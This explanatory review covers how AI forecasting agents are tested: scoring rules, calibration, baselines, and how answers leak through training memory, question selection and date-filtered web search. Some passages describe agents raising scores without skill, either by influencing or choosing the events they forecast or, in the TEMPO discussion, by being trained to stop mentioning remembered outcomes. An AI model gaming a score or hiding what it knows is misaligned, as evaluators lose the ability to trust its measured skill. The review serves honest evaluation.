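# Testing the forecasting ability of AI agents that can search and act

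## What a forecasting test measures and what it assumes

A forecasting agent is a language model that uses web search, and sometimes other tools, to estimate the probabilities of future events, such as a central bank raising interest rates next month. Researchers test these agents much as meteorologists have long checked weather forecasts. They collect the agent's probabilities for many events, find out which events happened, and compute a score from the differences between the probabilities and the outcomes.

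Developers want to measure forecasting ability because a model cannot pass the test by recalling its training text, and because they can always find harder questions by looking further into the future. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs an AI benchmark called FutureEval, describes prediction as one of the few ways to check reasoning against reality. It also gives the reason that matters most for safety work, which is that a track record shows how far people can trust an AI system when it rates a risk as too small to worry about. Human forecasting is slow and expensive, as *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) points out, so an AI forecaster of known accuracy would have many uses.

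### One question from wording to score

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) introduced FABench, a set of 287 yes-or-no questions that all share one forecast date, 1 July 2026. The forecast date is when the agent makes its forecast, or pretends to. One of the questions is whether the first estimate of UK GDP growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter.

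The words "first estimate" matter because growth figures are routinely revised, and a revision can change the answer. The question's resolution source, the record that decides the answer, is a release by the Office for National Statistics (ONS) on 13 August. ONS's *GDP first quarterly estimate, UK* (2026) put growth at 0.4%, so the question resolves No. Seven weeks later ONS's *GDP quarterly national accounts, UK* (2026) revised the figure to 0.5%. The answer here is No with either figure, but with a threshold of 0.4% the August figure would have given No and the September figure Yes. Since 2000 the first and final estimates have differed by 0.27 percentage points on average. FABench also sets the threshold by rule, as the latest first-release value before the forecast date, so that nobody who knows the outcome can pick a convenient number.

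The quarter had ended by 1 July, so its GDP growth was already determined, but no estimate had been published. FABench therefore treats the question as open until publication, and the agent may use anything that was public before the forecast date. For instance, a search could find Caithness Business' *UK GDP* (2026), a local news page of 12 June that relayed official figures showing that GDP had risen 0.7% over the three months to April but fallen 0.1% in April itself. Only April belongs to the second quarter, so a careful forecaster gives the small fall more weight than the larger rise.

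The agent gathers such evidence with one tool for searching and another for reading pages, and in FABench it may make up to 100 calls per question. GPT-6 Astra made about 10 calls and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 33. The agent then returns a probability and a short rationale. Some test designers also explain the scoring to the agent. The prompt in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) supplies the question, the resolution criteria and a forecast date that the agent should treat as today, with a warning that overconfidence and reflexive hedging both lower the score.

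Search can reverse a forecast. Wang and colleagues also asked whether South Korea's central bank, the Bank of Korea, would hold its key interest rate at 2.50% on 16 July. The bank raised the rate, but models without tools expected a long run of holds to continue and gave a hold a probability of 0.60 to 0.83. With search, they found the committee's split vote, the governor's guidance and accelerating inflation, and none gave a hold a probability above 0.30.

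### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Evaluators average it over all questions:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. In the Bank of Korea case, a forecast of 0.83 scores 0.69 and a forecast of 0.30 scores 0.09. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Some benchmarks convert the average score into a Brier Index, $100(1-\sqrt{BS})$, on which constant 50% forecasts score 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.

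Squaring the error looks arbitrary, and the reason for it is honesty. Take a forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she reports 0.7, she expects to pay $0.3^2$ with probability 0.7 and $0.7^2$ with probability 0.3, which comes to 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 0.9, she expects $0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.81 = 0.25$, no better than the person who always answers 50%. In general, for a belief $q$ and a report $p$, the expected score is

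$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term depends only on the belief. The term before it is zero when the report equals the belief and positive otherwise, so reporting the belief is the single best choice. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one.

Plausible alternatives fail this test. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, mentions the linear score, which equals the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Under that rule our forecaster expects 0.58 points for reporting 0.7, 0.66 for 0.9 and 0.70 for claiming certainty, so she does best by claiming certainty. Plain accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, is proper but not strictly proper, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, because it gives the same score to any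 two forecasts on the same side of the threshold, such as 0.51 and 0.99.

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. It is also strictly proper. With natural logarithms and a 70% belief, reporting 0.7 has an expected score of −0.61 and reporting 0.9 has −0.76, where higher is better. The two rules treat forecasts near certainty very differently. Suppose an event has a true chance of one in a thousand and a forecaster calls it impossible. Compared with reporting the true chance, this raises her expected Brier penalty by only one in a million but makes her expected logarithmic penalty infinite. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) finds the Brier score more suitable where overconfidence is less dangerous. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*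 (2025), Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

### Calibration and discrimination

An average score mixes two abilities, calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. To measure calibration, evaluators usually sort forecasts into bins by stated probability, compare the mean forecast in each bin with the share of events that happened, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of forecasts in it. Discrimination, as it is commonly called, is the ability to give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that do not. Statisticians call it resolution, which is different from the resolution of a forecasting question.

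Good calibration alone is weak evidence of forecasting skill. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope, with a separate question about each. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about who is more likely to win. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. Her calibration is worse, since one in five of her 10% forecasts comes true, but her Brier score is better (0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better).

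Tests of real agents show the difference between calibration and discrimination. In FABench, Claude Opus 5.5 finished within one Brier Index point of GPT-6 Astra, but its average calibration gap was 0.110, compared with 0.058 for GPT-6 Astra. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) splits the Brier scores of four models on prediction-market questions into calibration and discrimination. The models' average forecast was as well calibrated as the market price but had only about half the market's discrimination. Moving such forecasts toward or away from 50% would not improve their discrimination. For that, the forecaster needs better evidence about individual questions or needs to use its evidence better.

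### Backtests and live tests

The answer to the GDP question was already public when GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. Wang and colleagues could still ask the question because FABench is a backtest, a test on resolved questions in which the agent may use only what was known at a past date. In a live test, evaluators ask questions whose answers do not yet exist and score the forecasts after the events.

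Paleka and colleagues call live testing the gold standard but explain that researchers often avoid it because results can take months or years. ForecastBench, a live benchmark, includes some forecasts ten years ahead. Even the GDP question would have required a 43-day wait, and a developer who then wanted to try a different prompt would have needed new questions and another wait. FABench's evaluators ran 584 forecasts in six hours and could give every model the same questions, with and without search.

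A backtest is faster than a live test but riskier, because the answer already exists, often on thousands of web pages, and the evaluators have to keep all of it from the agent. Researchers use the term "leakage" for any route by which later information reaches the forecaster. A live test prevents leakage without any filtering because the answer doesn't exist yet.

### Baselines

A Brier score of 0.17 means little without a baseline. The least demanding baseline is a constant 50% forecast, and agents beat it by less than one might expect. The best agent in FABench had about 31% less squared error than this baseline, and on 76 of the 287 questions the models did worse on average than the baseline, with or without search.

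The base rate is a harder target. It is the share of similar events that happened in the past, and a forecaster who gives that share $b$ every time has an expected score of $b(1-b)$. In *rTaste* (2026), a study in which AI agents design experiments and forecast their results, the base rate scored 0.240 and the agents scored 0.192. The study calculated the rate for each group of experiments from the other groups. This is the fair method because a forecaster can't know the rate within a test set until the results are in.

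Scores from different question sets also can't be compared directly, because the sets have different base rates. In an earlier FABench set of 300 market questions, only 22% resolved Yes, so a forecaster who answered 22% to every question, without researching any of them, would have scored 58.4 on the Brier Index. GPT-6 Astra got the same score using full search on the July questions, of which 62% resolved Yes.

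A crowd forecast or a market price sets a higher bar because it pools what many informed people know, but it has to be taken at the same time as the model's forecast. In ForecastGym, where lower scores are better, the market scored 0.215 when collection began and 0.176 at the last forecast before the event. The four main models scored between 0.217 and 0.244 at that last forecast. The best of them was clearly behind the market at that point, though it would have looked level if compared with the opening price.

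Expert panels are the most expensive baseline. ForecastBench compares models with the median forecast of ordinary survey respondents and with that of superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments. To limit the expense, Karger and colleagues gave the human groups 200 questions and the models 1,000.

### Three conditions

These comparisons measure forecasting skill only if three conditions hold. The agent must not have access to the answer when it makes the forecast. It must work out the probability itself rather than copy someone else's. And it must not affect the outcome, either through the announcement of its forecast or through anything else it does. How hard these conditions are to meet depends on what the agent can do.

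A static model has no tools, so it cannot affect the event it forecasts and can reach the answer only through its training. Developers state a cutoff date for the training data, but the date is approximate. OpenAI gave October 2023 for a version of GPT-4o, and when Paleka and colleagues asked it about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023, it denied any record of one. When they added a line to the prompt stating that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They concede that this may have been a guess, because the press was already discussing a November meeting in October. The training data may also include old human forecasts, so the model may be repeating those rather than producing its own.

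Both problems grow when the model has a search engine. Tao and colleagues reran their agents' queries after 60 questions had settled, using filters meant to exclude later pages, and one provider's results nearly gave away the outcome for 92% of the questions. A search can also return betting odds on the event. An agent that repeats those odds will score about as well as the market without having forecast anything, which is why both FABench and ForecastGym hide market prices in their main tests. Using questions that are still open prevents leaked answers, but agents can still find the odds.

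An agent that can act, by trading, posting or running experiments, may violate the remaining condition because it can influence what it forecasts. The agents in *rTaste* forecast the results of experiments they had designed, so they influenced how predictable those results were. An agent that registers near-certain events improves its score without forecasting any better. The study's comparison with an outside reader, a model that saw only the source paper and the registered plans, guards against this to some extent, since easy events are easy for both. The two Brier scores differed by 0.006, well within the margin of error. A backtest on past events avoids the problem because the results are already fixed, whereas a live test leaves time to intervene. The proof that honest reporting gives the best expected score also assumes that the event's probability is fixed. An agent able to raise that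 probability from 70% to 95% cuts its best expected Brier score from 0.21 to about 0.05 while still reporting truthfully.

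## Answers leaked by the model's memory or by the choice of questions

An agent can have the answer to a backtest question even when its web access is blocked. The answer may be in its training data, or the question's selection or wording may reveal the outcome.

### Why a training cutoff is no guarantee

Evaluators usually guard against memory by asking only about events after the model's training cutoff. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish this date to warn users where answers become unreliable, not to separate training data from test data. The date may describe only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers then train the model further on human ratings and other material, some of it newer. Unless GPT-4o guessed, that would explain how it could date the Biden–Xi meeting, which became public only after the model's stated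 cutoff.

Answers can also leak through the system prompt, a text that the provider places before every conversation. According to a published copy, the prompt for Anthropic's Claude app stated that Donald Trump had taken office on 20 January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) measured models' knowledge cutoffs by asking more than 30 models 1,713 questions about dated news events and looking for the points where accuracy dropped sharply. Most drops came before the stated cutoff. For example, OpenAI gives July 2024 for gpt-oss-120b, but that model's accuracy fell in September 2023. A drop after the stated cutoff is dangerous for a forecasting test because the model may already know some of the answers. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had a stated cutoff of September 2021, but its accuracy dropped a second time only in April 2022,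 which suggests seven months of extra knowledge.

An early drop in a model's accuracy doesn't make it safe to test on later events, because it may still know about some of them. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate about events after February 2023 but still answered many questions about the following 22 months. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for backtesting, notes that effective cutoffs also differ between topics and sources. Asking a model for its cutoff isn't reliable either, since Grok-4 gave a date about a year too early.

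The strict bound is the model's release date, since most providers don't change a version's weights after releasing it. This bound fails if the provider later updates the system prompt. Paleka and colleagues consider a buffer of a few months after the cutoff prudent, but developers now release models so soon after the cutoff that the buffer may end at about the release date.

Either choice reduces the number of usable questions. If a model is released in September and tested in December, only three months of events are usable, and no forecast in the test can look further ahead than that. A comparison of several models has to start from the newest one's release. Using older models would lengthen the period, but *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that they forecast less well and lack recent background knowledge. There are also fewer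 good questions than the totals suggest. Between 1,000 and 6,000 questions a month resolved on the prediction site Manifold in late 2024, but some were like "Will I lift weights today?", and more than half had attracted fewer than 12 forecasters.

### How much memory inflates a score

Testers can check for memorized answers by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, but scores can also drop without any leak, because the model's background knowledge goes stale. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions, by up to 0.061 on the Brier score measured against the crowd's. A model trained on data up to August has more relevant information about the political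 situation in September than in the following March, even though it has seen no outcomes from either month.

Zhang and Stadie also prove that evaluators cannot distinguish this legitimate advantage from leakage using only forecasts and outcomes, however many questions they add. Equal scores before and after the cutoff therefore don't prove that a backtest is free of leakage. Zhang and Stadie's own check assumes that the stated cutoffs are correct, which may not be true for the reasons above, but the models' differences shrank together when they compared all five over the same period.

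Even a partial memory matters a great deal. Suppose an honest forecast would be $h$, the outcome is $y$, and memory pulls the forecast a fraction $w$ of the way toward the outcome:

$$p = (1-w)h + wy.$$

If memory moves a forecast a fraction $w$ of the way to the true outcome, the error is multiplied by $1-w$ and the Brier score by $(1-w)^2$. Suppose an event happened, and the model would have given it 30% without any memory of the outcome, for a score of 0.49. If memory pulls the forecast halfway to certainty, it becomes 65% and the score falls by three quarters, to about 0.12. The formula also implies that leakage improves scores most on surprising events, where the forecast without memory would have been bad. These are the questions on which forecasters most need to show skill.

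To test this, Zhang and Stadie planted leaks. They trained two copies of a Qwen model on 95 million tokens of text, which included invented news reports about forecasting questions. The text was the same for both copies, except that only one copy's reports stated the outcomes. A single report stating the outcome improved the Brier score on its question by about 0.01, and 64 such reports improved it by 0.063. The two copies did equally well on questions without reports. The gain was 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of questions as on the easiest fifth, although the formula overestimated the gain on the hardest ones.

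For released models, they looked for a sudden drop at the cutoff. They reasoned that background knowledge fades gradually, while memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff. GPT-5.5's advantage over forecasts that related models had made before the events fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% interval from 0.057 to 0.124. That is about twice the gap between the market and the best model in ForecastGym. However, only 60 questions came before the cutoff, and a comparison with other companies' models found a smaller drop that chance could explain. Three other models showed no significant drop at their cutoffs, but the test could have missed drops smaller than roughly 0.05 to 0.11.

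### Asking a model to forget

If an instruction could make a model ignore everything after a chosen date, evaluators could test it on decades of past events. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told models to pretend that their knowledge ended at a given date. When a question was directly about something that had changed since, such as who was president, the models gave the older answer about 82.5% of the time. They did so only 19.2% of the time when the later event affected the answer indirectly, as it does in most forecasting questions. For instance, a model with no information from after 2018 would answer that the Tokyo Olympics would take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 had not yet happened.

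Better prompts help somewhat. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models first restate the pretended cutoff and recall relevant facts from before it. This raised GPT-4o's success rate on the indirect questions from 51% to 66%. The standard request to think step by step lowered it to 25%, possibly because the extra reasoning brought up events after the cutoff.

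In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the instruction on forecasting itself. They gave nine models 477 resolved Metaculus questions and told them to use no information from after 1 January 2023. Some questions had resolved before every model's real cutoff, and the rest had resolved after all the cutoffs. The instruction closed 48% of the difference in Brier scores between the two groups. Human forecasters had scored about the same on both groups (0.232 and 0.243), so difficulty does not explain the remaining 52%.

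Some of this may have another cause, though. The later questions were also further from January 2023, so even a model that followed the instruction perfectly might have done worse on them. That less easily explains a difference between models on the same questions. Questions from the last quarter of 2024 fell after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's, and DeepSeek did better on them, scoring 0.136 against GPT-5.1's 0.204. On questions that neither could have seen, GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead. The later training evidently helped DeepSeek despite the instruction, whether by supplying answers or only background.

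Reading the model's reasoning isn't enough to tell whether an answer has leaked. Some leaks are obvious, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, answered with certainty, and cited parliamentary votes that took place that year. But Li and colleagues found no reference to later events in 98.8% of the reasoning from models trained specifically to reason, and those models had a larger remaining gap (0.097) than the others (0.067). Gao, Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning models did much better on the indirect questions. Both findings can hold because the two studies measured different things. A model can give the answer that suits the pretended date and still be too accurate when it states probabilities.

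*Fake Date Tests* changes only the date in a prompt, so it avoids comparing different questions. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave a model the current US interest rate, growth and inflation, asked for a forecast one year ahead, and told it to ignore everything it knew from three years before the forecast date onward. They then repeated the prompt with the same figures but changed the forecast date to February 2030, after the model's release. A model that followed the instruction should have produced the same forecasts both times, since it could use only older knowledge and the figures in the prompt.

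They ran each prompt 100 times for 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025 on Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. All three models failed. The figures for November 2008 were growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and an interest rate of 1%. With the true date attached, the models mostly treated these as the start of a recession. When the same figures were dated 2030, the models put more weight on the risk of rising prices and forecast higher interest rates, growth and inflation. DeepSeek's explanations for 2008 often sounded reasonable and mentioned nothing forbidden, and looked suspicious only when compared with the 2030 version.

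A model might also react to the date itself. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by moving the date around within the future, where the model has nothing to remember. The forecasts usually changed much less, although Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the season. A second version of the test sets the pretended cutoff at the forecast date, as an ordinary backtest does, and all three models failed that too. This failure is harder to interpret because a model legitimately has more background for May 2021 than for 2030. Neither version measures how much the leak improves the Brier score, but both take little effort, and an evaluator can run them before trusting a backtest.

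Training may work better than instructions. In *TEMPO* (2026), Zhang and Stadie rewarded models for citing only evidence from before the date in the prompt, and rewarded accuracy only once they did so. Leakage fell from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. But the method checks the dates of the claims a model cites, so it could also teach a model to stop mentioning what it remembers. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026), which estimates how much of the reasoning behind a prediction depends on later facts, has the same weakness.

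Li and colleagues conclude that evaluators should stop using events from before the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie would keep them if evaluators can estimate the inflation using a clean comparison model or a known cutoff. That looks difficult in practice, because their own estimates for released models were too imprecise to rule out leaks of 0.05. Events after the release date are the safer choice for a score meant as evidence of skill.

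### Questions that could only have resolved one way

A model with no memory of the outcome can still deduce it if the evaluators chose questions because their answers were known. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage. For example, someone in 2021 could sensibly have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in April 2026. If an evaluator in 2025 includes this question in a set of old questions that have already resolved, the answer must be No, because a Yes was impossible before 2026. A model can work this out without any view about her health, as long as it realises when the test is taking place.

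In general, let $a$ be the probability that a question has resolved Yes by the time of the test, and $b$ the probability that it has resolved No. Among questions that have resolved, the chance of a Yes is

$$P(\text{Yes} \mid \text{resolved}) = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

For the question about the Queen, $a$ is zero until 2026. The opposite case is more common, because many questions are about whether something will happen before a distant deadline. One real question was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Such a question can resolve Yes at any time but No only at the deadline. If it appears in a set of questions resolved by early 2024, its answer must be Yes, however unlikely a war had seemed, because $b$ is zero.

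Paleka and colleagues looked for such cases in published datasets. They found them in at least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 dataset by Danny Halawi and colleagues, which covers questions resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. In PROPHET, a 2025 benchmark, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for this reason. If a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.20 got a tenth of its questions right with certainty, its score would improve to about 0.18, enough to reorder closely ranked models. It is unknown whether any model used this shortcut.

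The remedy is to select questions by deadline, using only those for which either answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. The question about the Queen became usable in April 2026, and the one about Sudan will be usable in 2036. This rule mainly excludes long-range questions, and it further narrows a selection already limited by the model's memory. For the model released in September and tested in December, the events must come after September and the deadlines before December.

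### Questions written from old news

Because so few questions survive, some researchers have language models write new ones from news reports published after the cutoff. This produces many questions on almost any subject, but the model writes each one from a report that already contains the answer.

News reports mostly cover things that happened, so questions taken from them tend to have the answer Yes. A newspaper reports that schools in Nevada closed this week, for example, but has no reason to mention that schools in Washington stayed open. The questions also often include details that nobody would have thought to ask about beforehand. A 2025 dataset by Hui Dai and colleagues includes a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on one particular block of a named Detroit street in early November 2024. A forecaster would put the chance near zero unless they guessed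 that the question came from a news report, in which case they would say Yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset is overly specific in this way, though they admit that the judgement is subjective.

Some questions are also missing. If a company closes early in 2025, reporters stop writing about it, so nobody later generates a question about its revenue that autumn. A forecaster in 2024 could well have been asked that question, and the correct answer would have been zero.

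To measure how much such clues help, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on earlier questions from the dataset and tested it on later ones. The model had no access to news or search and no knowledge of the period. It answered over 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. On questions that people had written for Metaculus and Manifold, the same method reached only 55% and 59%. A high score on the generated questions can therefore come from recognising their style.

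Prompts that hide the source partly solve the problem. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), an earlier paper by Paleka with other co-authors, forbids the question writer to include any hint that the question came from a later article. That project and Dai's team also altered some questions slightly to make the answer No, which balances the answers but leaves the odd details in place. A small classifier like DeBERTa can show how much of the problem remains, with little compute.

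Strict filtering discards many questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) started from about 248,000 articles and, after its checks, had no usable question from 40% of them and only one from another 21%. The filtering was worthwhile, since a model trained on the unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting, while one trained on the filtered questions improved. An evaluator can also avoid news reports and generate questions by a fixed rule, as FABench does with its thresholds. This limits the variety of questions, because a rule needs a regularly published figure and most political or legal events don't have one.

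### Training on past events

Developers can also use resolved questions to train a forecaster, and the answer to one question can then reveal the answer to another. If, during training, a model learns who won a presidential election and is later asked who will win the primary of the winner's party, it already has the answer, because the winner of the election must have won the primary first. The model is then rewarded for remembering the election result and learns less about forecasting.

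Putting the questions in date order stops later events from revealing earlier ones, but it creates a subtler problem, because the model learns something about the events so far at each training step. Suppose a question asks, from the standpoint of January, whether a central bank will raise rates in June. If the model has already been trained on the decisions of March and April, it is really being trained to forecast a few weeks ahead, even though the prompt describes a forecast five months ahead. Paleka and colleagues see no complete solution, and would like a training method that penalises memorising particular events. A developer could leave a gap of five months before each such question, but would have to discard most of the events in between.

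Events from before the model's cutoff cannot replace later ones, because a model that remembers the outcome doesn't need to search or reason. Training only on events after the cutoff avoids this problem, but those events cover a short period, and the model may mistake that period's patterns, such as a long run of rising prices, for general rules. The final test must use events later than all the training events, so evaluators cannot use any month of questions that a developer uses for training.

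## How web search lets the answer in

Even if a model learned nothing about an event during training, it can find the outcome in a backtest by searching the present-day web. Most evaluators try to prevent this with a date filter. Google lets users add "before:" and a date to a query, DuckDuckGo has a date-range setting, and commercial search services for AI agents offer similar filters. The evaluator's software attaches the forecast date to each query, so the agent should receive only pages from before that date.

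### New text under old dates

A search engine keeps one date for each page, usually an estimate of when the page first appeared. The date filter compares that date with the forecast date. If the page passes, the engine returns a recent version of its text, which may be years newer than the recorded date.

The simplest failure occurs when a publisher updates an old page after the search's cutoff date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched Google for pages from before 11 November 2021 about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. The results included a database of missile launches that first appeared in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. Wikipedia can cause the same problem. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, queried a search service about the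 chess player Arjun Erigaisi with a cutoff of 21 July 2024. It used the current Wikipedia article and returned the fact that he had passed a rating of 2800 in December 2024. With the same cutoff, a query about Tapestry shares returned a price from July 2025, taken from a live widget on a finance site.

Even if an article has not been edited since publication, other material on the page can leak the answer. For the missile question, Google also returned a 2016 article whose text contained nothing new, but a list of related articles on the page mentioned a launch in December 2023. Comments and advertisements can also leak answers.

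Sometimes the date itself is wrong. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation of atomic-bomb survivors, and restricted the results to January to September 2024. One result was dated 14 January but highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. Checking the date printed on the page doesn't always help. El Lahib and colleagues found a page that gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. This detail settled a question about whether NATO would gain a member before 2024.

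A page can also leak the answer by omission. For a 2021 question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, Google returned a CNN timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and listed no war. The page doesn't state the answer, but a reader can infer it.

### Ranking by what mattered later

Even if every page in the results is old and unedited, the choice of pages can leak information about the answer. A search for pages from 2019 still uses today's ranking system, which reflects what people have come to care about since then.

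Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020. One of the top results had a wrong date, and another was an article on how the Electoral College works, an odd match unless one knows that a crowd stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 while Congress was counting the electoral votes. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, although Wuhan is a large city with much else to write about. Those results would give an agent in a 2018 backtest on pandemic risk a hint that no forecaster had at the time.

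A filter that inspects pages one by one can't catch this, because no single page contains anything new. The problem is also hard to prove, since nobody outside Google can rerun its 2018 ranking. Paleka and colleagues describe some of their examples only as strong suspicions. Evaluators could use a simple search system that only matches words, or one built on an older language model. Either would avoid most of the problem but would probably find worse evidence.

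### An audit of two search engines

To find out how common leaks are, El Lahib and colleagues took 393 resolved Metaculus questions and had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries for each. They ran the queries on Google and DuckDuckGo with the question's opening date as the cutoff, and collected about 100 pages per question from each engine. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b then compared each page with the cutoff and the known answer, and rated the leak from 0 (nothing relevant) to 4 (the page reveals the answer). About a third of the pages contained information from after the cutoff. The table gives the share of questions with at least one page at each level.

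| Worst leak in the results | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| On the topic, at least | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Weak hint, at least | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Major leak, at least | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Direct answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

A major leak allows a strong inference about the answer or settles part of the question. Two people also rated 134 of the pages. The model's ratings matched theirs on 76% of these pages and were usually one step off on the rest. The model's ratings are therefore imprecise, but not enough to change the conclusion.

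A backtest that uses a date filter leaks more as it ages. For questions that opened in 2021, 46% of the pages Google returned contained later information, compared with 27% for questions that opened in 2025, presumably because publishers have had longer to edit the older pages.

El Lahib and colleagues also measured how leaked answers affect forecasts. They chose 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after gpt-oss-120b's knowledge cutoff, for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer. The model's Brier score was 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with only the leak-free pages, and 0.108 with only the major leaks and direct answers (the paper's abstract gives 0.10).

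That is the effect when a page leaks the answer and the model reads little else. On average, only 2.6 of the roughly 100 pages for each of these questions gave the answer, so an agent that read ten of them at random would find one about a quarter of the time. Real agents probably find one more often, because they search for the event itself. When ForecastGym reran its agents' own queries, one provider's results came close to revealing most of the outcomes.

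The leak-free score is also weak evidence that ranking alone leaked little on these questions. Google's current system had chosen those pages too, about 73 per question, and they helped the model no more than having no pages at all. If ranking alone leaked much, the score should have improved, but the model may have made poor use of so much text.

### What a small leak is worth

Suppose a forecaster would score 0.24 without leaks, but search reveals the answers to 10% of the questions, on which it then scores a perfect zero. If it would have averaged 0.24 on those questions too, its overall score falls by a tenth, to 0.216, just as it would if the model could deduce the answers. That is a large improvement by the field's standards. A 2024 paper by Danny Halawi and colleagues, for example, treated a difference of more than 0.02 as a large margin. Leaked answers, like memorized ones, help most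 when outcomes are surprising. If the forecaster would have averaged 0.49 on the leaked questions, its overall score falls to 0.191.

This calculation wrongly assumes that the forecaster believes every leak and interprets it correctly. When gpt-oss-120b saw only pages that revealed the answer, it still scored 0.129, slightly worse than when it also saw the major leaks. El Lahib and colleagues suggest that the additional pages helped it confirm what it had read.

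Leaks also distort rankings, because some agents find more of them than others. Alur and colleagues tried several models in their forecasting system on questions from prediction markets. gpt-oss-120b got the best score, 0.108, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 0.120 and slightly ahead of the market price. They then found that 17% of its news queries had returned later information, affecting 57% of the benchmark's questions, and concluded that the score was illusory. More questions than queries were affected, in percentage terms, because an agent makes several queries per question, so a low leak rate per search result can still mean a much higher rate per question.

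### Filters that read the pages

Because a date filter checks only a page's date, newer backtests add a content filter, a language model that reads the text and removes results containing later information. *OracleProto* tested four models on the same 300 questions without search, with the date filter alone, and with both filters. On a scale where 100 is perfect, GLM-5 scored 45 without search, 72 with the date filter alone, and 56 with both filters. Adding the content filter lowered the other three models' scores by 13 to 15 points. In the main benchmark, all 27 combinations of model and settings scored within 11 points of one another, so the choice of filter mattered more than the choice of model.

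Some of that difference isn't leakage, because the content filter also removed harmless material such as speculation and schedules for future events. The filter let through only about 40% of the results, and 1.37% of those still contained later facts. An agent can fetch up to 20 results per question, of which about eight would pass the filter. If the remaining leaks were spread at random, about one question in ten would include at least one, though many of the leaked facts would have no bearing on the answer.

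*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) combines a content filter with a date filter, blocks the websites used to resolve the questions, and cuts off series of prices and statistics at the forecast date. A second model still found information from after that date in 1.5% of the remaining results. Cutting off a series also doesn't restore the original figures if they have since been revised. Enron, for instance, drastically revised its past earnings, and many databases now hold only the revised figures.

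*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that has access to the correct answer. The filter checks both search results and the pages that the agent opens, and removes anything that reveals the answer or shows a date after the cutoff. On 61 resolved questions, five models scored between 48 and 69 points with unrestricted search and between 23 and 35 with the filter.

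One question asked for the highest price of Apple shares on 23 January 2026. Without the filter, the agent gave the exact figure, $249.41, in all three runs. With the filter, it answered $250.90, $250.92 and $252.40, which are reasonable forecasts from the previous day's prices. A date filter alone would not have been enough to keep the answer out, because a page of historical share prices gains a new row every trading day but keeps its address and old date.

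Chai and colleagues checked 300 of the filter's decisions by hand. It had caught 65 of 67 leaks and wrongly blocked 18 of 233 harmless items. One of the two leaks it missed involved a question about which film would top the US box office chart in March 2026. A single line in a search result dated 2019 named the winner, *Hoppers*.

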